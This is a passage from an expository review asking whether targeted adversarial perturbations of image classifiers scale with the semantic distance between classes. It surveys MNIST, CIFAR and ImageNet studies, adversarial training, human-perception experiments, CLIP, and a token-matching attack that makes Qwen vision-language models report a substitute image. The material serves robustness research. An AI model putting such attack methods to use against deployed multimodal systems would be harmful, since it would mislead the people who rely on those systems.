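In some of Mopuri and colleagues' examples, the confused classes look alike but are not especially close in meaning. DeepFool made GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, confuse brain coral with jackfruit. The two have a Wu–Palmer similarity of 0.46, which is unremarkable because half of all ImageNet pairs score above 0.4. But both have a bumpy surface, and their visual similarity was 0.23, while 95% of pairs score below 0.1. The network also confused yurts with alps, which share a shape and often a background of sky and open land.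 Mopuri and colleagues call such cases uncommon. The top-ranked classes usually resemble each other in both looks and meaning, so most landing classes cannot show whether the confusion depends on looks or meaning.

All of this evidence concerns a photograph's nearest neighbours. A network could place huskies next to malamutes without placing aeroplanes farther from huskies than teapots are. The argument depends on the order of such distant classes, because its conclusions are based on the large perturbations that hard targets require.

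Kurakin and colleagues expected the least likely class to be very different from the true one. Mopuri and colleagues offer some support: among attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image, the iterative least-likely-class method produced the greatest differences in meaning. But almost any wrong class would be very different from the true one. About 95% of ImageNet class pairs fall below the Wu–Palmer similarity of 0.7 that Mopuri and colleagues used as their cut-off, and 87% of the wrong classes for a dog photograph are not canines. The least likely class is therefore probably unlike the true one, but this result does not show that it is the most unlike.

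Their comparison also shows that perturbations with similar size limits can move images to classes at very different semantic distances. Universal perturbations, which apply one pattern to every image, generally led to more distant classes than perturbations computed for each image, even when both had an L∞ limit of 10 out of 255.

### What it costs to go from one class to another

A more direct test compares the perturbation size needed for every combination of source and target class. Papernot and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). They attacked 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST test set towards each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 90,000 attacks. They used the same method as in the digit-reading experiments described earlier, which turned two pixels fully on at each step. An attack counted as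 a failure if it had not succeeded by the time 14.5% of the pixels had changed.

The difficulty of an attack varied with the source and target digits. The digits 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into something else, while 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy and 1 and 7 were very hard. For pairs with low success rates, the successful attacks also changed more pixels.

To combine these two results, Papernot and colleagues defined the hardness of a target $t$ for a source $s$ as

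$$H(s,t) = \int \varepsilon(s,t,\tau)\, d\tau$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average share of pixels changed when the attack's success rate is $\tau$. In practice, they ran the attack with nine different limits on the number of changed pixels and added up the area under the resulting points. Suppose that, under three such limits, an attack succeeds on 20%, 60% and 100% of images while changing 1%, 3% and 5% of the pixels on average. The area is 0.4 × 2 plus 0.4 × 4, or 2.4. A target that needed twice as many pixels at each success rate would score 4.8.

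They also looked for a way to predict hardness without running the whole attack. Their "adversarial distance" uses a map of which pixels would help to reach the target on the attack's first step. The distance is 1 minus the share of pixels that would help, so a target counts as distant when that share is small.

This attack could only add ink, which may explain much of the pattern. A 1 has very little ink, so an attacker can draw a 0 or an 8 over it, but can't turn an 8 into a 1 without removing ink. Digits also have no obvious order of meaning beyond their shapes and values, so the experiment shows how much the perturbation size needed varies, but not whether it follows human concepts.

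Papernot and colleagues also tracked the network's probabilities during the attacks. In the pairs that needed the most changes overall, the image needed more changes before it left the source class. After that, all pairs needed a similar number of further changes to reach the target. A high total on these digits therefore mainly reflected how hard it was to move the image out of its source class. The target still mattered, since the same source was easier to turn into some digits than others, but mostly because it affected how many changes the image needed to leave the source class.

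*Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (Jere, Rossi and colleagues, 2019) compares the difficulty of attacks on CIFAR-10 with the semantic distance between classes in WordNet. The attack draws scratches over a few per cent of a photograph and searches for colours that make a ResNet-50 give the target class. Because the attacker sees only the network's output probabilities, the paper measures difficulty by the number of queries, or trial images submitted before the attack succeeds. This measures how long the search takes, not the size of the perturbation. The scratches could also use colour values outside the normal range.

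The WordNet distances in the table come from their similarity scores, which fit the formula $1/(d+1)$.

| Pair | Links in WordNet | Queries, first class to second | Queries, second class to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and truck | 2 | 2,462 | 1,400 |
| Bird and frog | 3 | 1,764 | 929 |
| Cat and dog | 4 | 1,169 | 677 |
| Plane and ship | 5 | 3,157 | 704 |
| Bird and plane | 14 | 889 | 1,456 |
| Frog and ship | 14 | 5,568 | 2,070 |
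| Car and deer | 18 | 6,393 | 1,480 |

Across all 45 pairs of classes, the number of queries needed, averaged over the two directions, has a rank correlation of about 0.69 with the number of WordNet links between the classes (identical rankings would give 1). This correlation comes almost entirely from the division between animals and vehicles, so it is weaker support for the argument than it first appears. Attacks within one of those groups took about 1,960 queries on average, and attacks from one group to the other took about 3,460. Whether a pair spans the two groups predicts the ranking slightly better (0.73) than the full WordNet distances do.

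Among the 24 pairs of an animal and a vehicle, the correlation between perturbation size and WordNet distance is about −0.1. Among the 15 pairs of animals it is about 0.53, so there may be a finer pattern, but these pairs include only six animals. Birds and planes needed the third-smallest perturbation of the 45 pairs, despite being 14 links apart in WordNet. They look alike in photographs, and both often appear against the sky.

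The individual figures may also be imprecise, because the results come from only 500 images. If each image had only one target, a typical combination rests on five or six attacks. Jere and colleagues only conjecture that attacks between similar classes are easier, and they conclude that a simple tree such as WordNet does not capture the kind of similarity that matters.

### Direction, target and starting image

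The number of queries depends on the direction of the change, whereas a mathematical distance is the same both ways. Turning a plane into a ship took 4.5 times as many queries as turning a ship into a plane. The query counts also violate the triangle inequality, under which a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Going from bird to ship took 4,607 queries on average, but the averages for bird to plane and plane to ship add up to only 4,046.

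Even with a perfect attack and exact measurements, changing one class into another can take a larger change than the reverse. Suppose images lie along a line, with the boundary between ships and planes at 0. If typical ship photographs are at −1 and typical plane photographs are at 4, a ship needs a change of 1 to be classified as a plane, while a plane needs a change of 4 to be classified as a ship. The average change needed depends on how far inside its own region each photograph starts. The detour through planes is also not a route that a single image follows, because its second part starts from ordinary photographs of planes, not from birds that the network already takes for planes.

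Averaging the two directions would still mix the relationship between two classes with properties of each class alone. In the results of Jere and colleagues, reaching "car" took 1,970 queries on average over the other nine classes, and reaching "ship" took 4,222. Cars and trucks were also much harder to turn into other classes than deer were. If the number of queries were just a fixed amount for the source class plus a fixed amount for the target class, it would vary a great deal between pairs without containing any information about which classes are alike.

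Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied a similar case in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Using Semantic Information*. They built one fixed perturbation for each target class on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by repeatedly finding the change that would move an image to the edge of the target's region, and combining the changes from a small set of images. Each perturbation made the network classify most images as the target, whatever their source class, and success rates were similarly high for every target. They think the patterns carry semantic information about the target.

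A perturbation that works from nearly every source carries little information about how the target differs from any one of them. But sources may still need different minimum perturbations, because a fixed pattern may be larger than necessary for some.

A class may be an easy target because its region of image space is large. When Mopuri and colleagues applied a universal perturbation to 50,000 photographs, GoogLeNet's predictions covered only 17% of the thousand classes. Earlier researchers had suggested that such dominant classes occupy a large part of image space. If a class's region borders nearly all the others, a small perturbation can move almost any image into it, however different that image is from the class's members.

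The perturbation size needed also varies between images of the same class. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the smallest perturbations that would transfer from one network to another. The size needed correlated at between −0.54 and −0.66 with the ratio of the second-highest class probability to the highest, so images that the network was already unsure about tended to need smaller changes. The average L∞ size could differ by as much as 8/255 between two random samples of 1,000 photographs. If one class in a study has clearer photographs than another, it will look more distant from the other classes.

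The probability that makes a class the "least likely" one is not a clean measure of difference either. For a network whose probabilities match its training data, the logit of class $t$ is, up to a constant shared by all classes,

$$z_t(x) = \log p(x \mid t) + \log p(t)$$

The second term depends only on how common the class is. A class with a hundredth as many training images as another gets a logit 4.6 lower, regardless of what the picture shows. In the ImageNet collection that Deng and colleagues used, classes had between 200 and 1,500 training images, so class frequency could account for a logit difference of 2.

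Overconfidence also distorts the probabilities. Suppose a network gives three classes logits of 10, 8 and 0, so the third class has a probability of about 0.00004. Doubling all the network's logits lowers that probability to about 0.000000002 but doesn't move the decision boundaries. The minimum perturbation needed to reach the third class therefore stays the same, even though that class's probability is now about 20,000 times lower.

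A weak attack uses larger perturbations than necessary, and the excess is greatest for hard targets, so it can make classes look farther apart than they are.

### Evidence for a class that people cannot see

Even a perfectly measured perturbation might reflect features unrelated to meaning as people understand it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations work through "non-robust features", patterns in ordinary images that predict the class well but are easily disrupted by small changes and make no sense to people.

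One of their experiments isolates such patterns. The researchers alter each training image so that a network assigns it to a target class, then label it as that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". If they choose the targets at random, only the perturbations predict the labels, not what people see in the pictures. They then train a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures. It learns to classify unaltered images, so the perturbations must contain patterns that real members of the target class also have.

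Perturbation size may reflect how faint or bold the target class's most useful patterns are, which is a serious problem for treating it as a measure of semantic distance. Suppose photographs of aeroplanes contain a faint texture that other photographs lack, and the network relies on it heavily. An attacker can add that texture to a photograph of a husky with a very small change. The change is small because the texture is faint, and the network might still have quite separate features for huskies and aeroplanes. Similarly, a large perturbation may mean only that the target's most useful patterns are bold.

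*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the perturbation size needed to reach a target class could still partly follow how similar the classes seem to people, since related animals share many such parts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way that natural image features are, reasoning that, if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

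*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of network weights without directly using features of the data. If the smallest perturbation that reaches a target class relies on a bug, its size mostly reflects an accident of training, and another network trained on the same images might not have that bug.

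### A test that would separate these influences

A researcher could test the argument with pairs of classes that are similar in meaning or appearance but not both. Brain coral and jackfruit look alike but are unrelated, and a canoe and an ocean liner are related but look different. People would rate how similar each pair is in meaning and, separately, in appearance, so the result would not depend on WordNet's odd gaps. The researcher would then use several strong attacks to push many images from each class toward the other, and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

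A regression could separate the possible causes. For an image $x$ of source class $s$ and a target class $t$, let $D_t(x)$ be the smallest perturbation found, and fit

$$\log D_t(x) = a_s + b_t + c\,m(x) + \beta\,h(s,t) + \gamma\,v(s,t) + \text{error}$$

The terms $a_s$ and $b_t$ account for how hard it generally is to leave the source class and reach the target class, including the effects of rare classes and large regions. The term $m(x)$, the gap between the image's two highest logits, accounts for the network's confidence in its answer. Finally, $h$ measures how much the two classes differ in meaning, and $v$ measures how much they differ in appearance.

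If the argument is right, $\beta$ should be clearly positive. A value of 0.1 would mean that each extra unit of difference in meaning goes with a perturbation about 10% larger. If $\beta$ were near zero and $\gamma$ large, perturbation size would follow visual difference instead. The researcher should not also hold the logit gap between source and target constant, because a difference in meaning may increase the perturbation needed by widening that gap.

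The test would need several networks with the same design but different starting weights. The perturbation size needed is more likely to reflect something in the images if it stays similar across these networks, and may come from bugs if it varies. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* suggests also analysing adversarial examples that use non-robust features separately from those that do not.

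Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) have already gathered much of the data, since the 30 dishes in Food-30 alone give 870 source-target pairs. A researcher with their unpublished figures for each pair, and people's ratings of how similar the dishes are in appearance and in kind, could run a first version of this regression without generating any new attacks.

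## Does the answer change for robust classifiers and vision-language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from undefended classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Adversarial training makes the faint patterns that fool such classifiers less useful, so the four-step argument is most likely to hold for networks trained that way. Vision-language models, which connect images with text, pose a different problem because they have no fixed list of classes from which to pick the least likely.

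### How adversarial training raises the minimum perturbation

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each image. Adversarial training lowers the highest loss that an attacker can cause within a budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \epsilon} J(x+\delta, y;\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. An attack such as projected gradient descent searches for the worst $\delta$. If the training succeeds for an image, no perturbation within ε changes its class, so the minimum perturbation for every wrong class is larger than ε.

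Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, explain what the network has to give up, using an artificial dataset with two classes, +1 and −1. Each example has one strong feature, which matches the class 95% of the time, and many weak features, which are only slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.04 for one class and −0.04 for the other. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses it is right more than 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.08 reverses the sign of that average, making the classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, but the attacker has to move that feature by 1 to reach the decision boundary.

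Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives one type of linear classifier more than 99% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% with one, while adversarial training gives it 95% in both cases. In this example, adversarial training also raises the typical minimum perturbation from 0.04 to 1 in L∞. In L2, however, the minimum falls from 4 to 1, because an attack on the ordinarily trained classifier has to change many features. Adversarial training therefore raises the minimum perturbation under the norm it uses, but not necessarily under others.

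Training against untargeted attacks protects an image from every wrong class at once, which may reduce the ratio between the distances to hard and easy targets. For example, if an undefended network had one wrong class at a distance of 0.5 and another at 3, the ratio would be 6. Adding 2 to both distances through training would lower it to 2. This effect would be consistent with the smaller ratios that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found on their most robust networks, though those networks differed from Carlini and Wagner's in many other ways.

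The same numbers show how a perturbation aimed at a distant class can become visible before it is large enough to succeed. If people notice changes of size 4 or more, they miss both perturbations on the undefended network. After adversarial training, reaching the near class takes a change of 2.5, which they still miss, but reaching the far class takes a change of 5, which they notice.

### Perturbations that look like the target class

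Adversarial training also changes what the perturbation looks like. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which shows where a small change to the image would change the loss most. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones they followed edges and other features that people can recognise.

Tsipras and colleagues then attacked both ordinary and robust networks with budgets much larger than those used in training. On photographs of nine groups of animals, the L2 budget was 1 in training and 40 in this test (with pixel values from 0 to 1). The altered images from ordinary networks looked like noisy versions of the originals, while those from robust networks often looked like members of another class. Tsipras and colleagues note that a perturbation this large can change an image's true class, in which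 case the result is no longer an adversarial example.

This is probably because a network trained to ignore small perturbations forces an attacker to make larger changes, and large patterns that distinguish cats from dogs tend to be ones that people use too. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, found the same with targeted attacks. When they altered photographs to push them towards a chosen class, the results resembled that class. They used this method to turn horses into zebras by adding stripes, and apples into oranges.

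Perturbation size, visibility and meaning are therefore more closely related on a robust network. Adding a faint aeroplane texture to a husky is no longer enough to fool it. But perturbation size probably correlates more with how different two classes look than with how different they are in meaning. A horse needs stripes over its whole body to become a zebra, although the two animals are closely related, while brain coral might need little change to pass for jackfruit.

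Robust networks can also rely on the wrong part of the image. Santurkar and colleagues trained an L∞-robust network solely to tell horses from zebras, and attacking it did not change the animals in meaningful ways. They suggest that a network given too simple a task may learn the backgrounds. The distance between "horse" and "zebra" would then depend on how much a meadow differs from a savannah.

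Another network's confident classification is weak evidence that these images look real. Santurkar and colleagues generated ImageNet pictures that scored 259 on the Inception Score, which rewards images that a classifier labels confidently. BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, scored 233. But their pictures did much worse than BigGAN's on a measure that compares generated pictures with real ones (36.0 versus 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which other networks also tend to classify confidently.

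### Modest changes that alter what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested the resemblance on people. They used four versions of ResNet-50 to make the perturbations, one trained normally and three trained adversarially at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The images were 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and the main tests allowed perturbations of up to 30 in L2. Each of 119 participants on Mechanical Turk saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect.

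In the untargeted test, the network trained at a budget of 3 produced the strongest effect. At a perturbation size of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network barely affected people. In the targeted test, people chose the attacker's category about 60% of the time, compared with roughly 11% for random guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target category, within the same limit, did not have this effect.

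The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the paper's published version, reports that people misclassified 11.6% of unaltered images and 13.4% of images with random noise of size 30, a difference well within the margin of error. Random noise of this L2 size therefore barely changes people's answers, while another pattern of the same size changes nearly all of them. This is a problem for how researchers score attacks, because they assume that every image within the size limit keeps its original label. If people label an altered dog image as a cat, a classifier that does the same has arguably not made an error.

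A perturbation of size 30 is much smaller than the distance between two unrelated photographs, which is typically about 130, but it is ten times the maximum that Gaziv and colleagues describe as typical in studies of attacks. Spread evenly, it changes each value by about 20 levels out of 255. Participants in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues called half of the altered pairs different at less than a third of that L2 size. People would almost certainly have noticed many of these changes with the original beside them. The experiment therefore shows that a perturbation much smaller than the distance between photographs can change what people report, but it does not show that an invisible one can.

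In a follow-up at size 20, the disruption was about as strong when people saw each image for 800 milliseconds as when they saw it for 200, so brief viewing does not explain the result. It might explain the effect of the pictures that Elsayed and colleagues showed for about 70 milliseconds. The starting image mattered only moderately. The target rate was 60% for ordinary test photographs, 51% for photographs of the same categories from another source, 55% for arbitrary pictures from sources such as social media, and 70% for images of pure noise.

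People still resisted the changes better than robust networks did. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted a second network of the same kind. Perturbations from the network adversarially trained at a budget of 1 affected people less than those from the network trained at 3, and training at 10 gave no further benefit.

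The study provides less evidence on whether some pairs of categories are easier than others. Gaziv and colleagues plot people's answers by category but do not relate the success rates to how similar the categories are. They infer from the 60% average that a small change can usually move a photograph into several other categories, but not always into all of them. They could have tested the semantic-distance claim on people by checking whether "dog" to "cat" took a smaller change than "dog" to "crab".

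### Similar classes as training targets

If robust training arranges classes by meaning, a robust network's mistakes should be mild, such as calling a maple an oak. Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022), in *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, measured how severe mistakes were on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups. For each network, they recorded the average WordNet similarity between the wrong answers and the true classes, and the share of wrong answers that fell in the right group.

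The adversarially trained network's wrong labels were considerably less similar in meaning to the correct labels than the ordinary network's were, even on heavily perturbed images. This is evidence against the idea that robust networks arrange classes by meaning, although their perturbations look more meaningful. The comparison is imperfect because the two networks misclassified different sets of images. The networks may also have confused classes that look alike but are unrelated in WordNet.

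They tried to improve the results by choosing the attack's target during training. For each image, they picked a target at random from the five classes closest to the true one in WordNet, ran a ten-step attack towards it, and trained the network on the result. They wanted to bring related classes closer together, so that when the network made an error, it would tend to choose a class related to the true one.

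With an L2 budget of 1, the targeted attacks often failed early in training, when untargeted attacks succeeded more often. Even a target that is close in meaning can therefore be harder to reach than the nearest wrong class. Raising the budget to 2.5 did not make mistakes less severe than the ordinary network's. Large perturbations could also visibly change the picture, and one altered ship had gained something like a car's wheel. Abreu and colleagues therefore split the label of each altered image equally between the true class and the target. Splitting the labels helped slightly, but the ordinary network was still better.

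Only a staged version, trained for 200 passes through the data with the split labels and then for 100 passes in the ordinary way, beat it. Its mistakes were milder than any other network's on images with large perturbations (L2 sizes from 1.5 to 2). Abreu and colleagues also compared it with the ordinary and adversarially trained networks on images damaged in 19 ways, such as blurring and changes in contrast.

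| Network with the mildest mistakes | Types of damage, lowest severity | Types of damage, highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11 | 4 |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 6 |
| Staged training with similar targets | 8 | 9 |

At the highest severity, the staged network made milder mistakes than the ordinary one for 15 of the 19 types. Choosing similar targets may not be the cause, because the staged network trained for 300 passes and the other two for 200, and no staged network began with untargeted attacks or random targets. Abreu and colleagues suggest that the final stage helped by letting the network use non-robust features again, which may carry more information about related classes than people expect.

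### Models without a fixed list of classes

CLIP, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2021, has no built-in list of classes. One part of the model turns an image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, another turns a phrase $t$ into a vector $g(t)$, and training on 400 million images with captions brings matching pairs close together. To classify a picture, a user supplies a list of phrases and compares each with the image:

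$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{e^{\cos(f(x),\,g(t))/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(f(x),\,g(t_j))/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. If the list contains "husky", "malamute" and "aeroplane", the least likely phrase for a husky photograph may be "aeroplane". If the user adds "a tax return", that phrase may become the least likely, even though the model and the photograph are the same. If the list contained every possible phrase, the least likely one might be a meaningless string.

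CLIP can also measure the similarity between class names. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, used it to choose targets for attacks on three ordinary ImageNet classifiers. For each true class, they targeted the classes with the most and least similar names. They prefer this to targeting the least-likely class, which can depend on incidental details of a photograph, such as its background. The table gives the range of success rates across the three classifiers.

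| Attack | Most similar target reached | Least similar target reached |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 12–27% | 0–1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 26–47% | 1–9% |
| SPSA (estimates the gradient from outputs) | 20–36% | 0–1% |
| Iterative method with momentum | 94–100% | 80–100% |
| Projected gradient descent | 99–100% | 99–100% |

The weaker attacks reached the similar target much more easily. The gap disappeared with projected gradient descent, which reached nearly every target. Success rates near 100% cannot show whether one target needs a larger perturbation than another, and Filus and Cruz-Duarte did not compare minimum perturbations. Carlini and Wagner's own L∞ attack reached even the hardest of 100 targets every time, so the low success rates for their method here probably reflect its settings. The results support a link between similarity and difficulty, but they do not separate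 similarity in meaning from similarity in appearance, and they come from classifiers with fixed lists of classes, not from attacks on CLIP.

Choosing targets with WordNet and with CLIP gave similar results for the nearest classes. For the most distant classes, the average success rate over all attacks and classifiers was 44% with WordNet and 39% with CLIP. Filus and Cruz-Duarte attribute WordNet's weakness to the large number of unrelated classes that share the same score.

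### Targeted attacks on models that answer questions

A model that answers questions about images can describe the same dog as "a husky", "a sled dog" or "an animal in the snow", so researchers have to decide which answers count as wrong and which count as the target. If every target answer also counts as wrong, the smallest perturbation that causes any wrong answer is still no larger than the smallest one that causes a target answer. Otherwise it can be larger. For example, a model might describe the dog correctly but add a cat that is not there. This is a targeted success if any mention of a cat counts as the target, but it is not an error if only the main object is scored.

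*Beyond Random Starts* (2026) uses a second picture, rather than a class label, as the target and asks the attacked model to describe both pictures in at most 20 words each. A language model, instructed to ignore fine details, then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Finding a minimum perturbation from these scores requires choosing a cut-off, and a stricter cut-off would give a larger perturbation.

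Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, give the clearest measurements of targeted attacks at small budgets. They attacked Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, two open models that convert an image into a sequence of vectors called tokens, each covering a fixed part of the picture, and pass these to a language model. The attack changes the source image so that each token resembles the token at the same position in a target image. For one sequence of $N$ tokens, the attacker maximises

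$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

within an L∞ budget. Qwen3-VL has four such sequences, and the attack averages over them. It assumes full access to the model, and the perturbation does not have to survive compression or transfer to another model.

Zhang and colleagues tested 469 pairs of photographs. They counted a replacement as complete only if the model's answers to separate questions identified the target as the main object, the target as present, and the source as absent.

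| L∞ budget | Qwen3-VL confirms the target | Qwen3-VL, complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL confirms the target | Qwen2.5-VL, complete replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 96.4% | 66.1% |

The target usually appeared in the answers before the source disappeared. A classifier that assigns one label per image can't output both, but these models can. Some descriptions merged the two pictures, and one placed the target's tabby cat on the stone steps from the source photograph. Whether a budget of 2, 4 or 8 is enough therefore depends on how complete the replacement has to be. On short videos, complete replacement reached 35.9% at a budget of only 1/255, though the videos came from a different dataset.

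These rates probably understate what an attacker can do. When Zhang and colleagues matched only three of Qwen3-VL's four token sequences, complete replacement at 4/255 rose from 38.2% to 50.1%. They used a single language model as the judge and did not check its scores against human ratings. They also did not test whether people could see the perturbations. Participants in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues noticed changes far more often at 8/255 than at 4/255, so the budget that replaces most images completely may also be noticeable to many viewers.

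The kind of target also matters. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attack with a budget of 4/255 made LLaVA, another open model, produce a fixed string 94% of the time, but could not make it consistently assert a false fact. In their own tests, an attack that optimised the model's answer to one question achieved complete replacement for only about 24% of pairs, even with a budget of 16/255. It did well on that question but much worse when the question changed.

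No published study appears to have measured the minimum targeted and untargeted perturbations for the same images on the same vision-language model. Zhang and colleagues cite untargeted attacks that reduce performance at 2/255, while earlier targeted attacks typically used 8/255 or 16/255. Some of that gap may have nothing to do with targeting, because many of the targeted attacks also had to transfer to models whose inner workings the attacker could not see. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, compared LLaVA with Llama 3.2 Vision on questions about images and found that Llama's accuracy fell less under attack. They ran only untargeted attacks, so their results don't show how the two perturbation sizes compare.

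There also appears to be no published measurement of how perturbation size depends on the similarity between the true answer and the target answer. Zhang and colleagues came close by choosing pairs from five ranges of WordNet similarity, from nearly unrelated to closely related, but their published success rates combine all five. Even separate rates would need careful interpretation, because the test for complete replacement may be harder to pass when the two things are alike. A model that has mistaken a car for a truck might still answer "yes" when asked whether the picture contains a car, and the attack would then count as incomplete for a reason unrelated to perturbation size.
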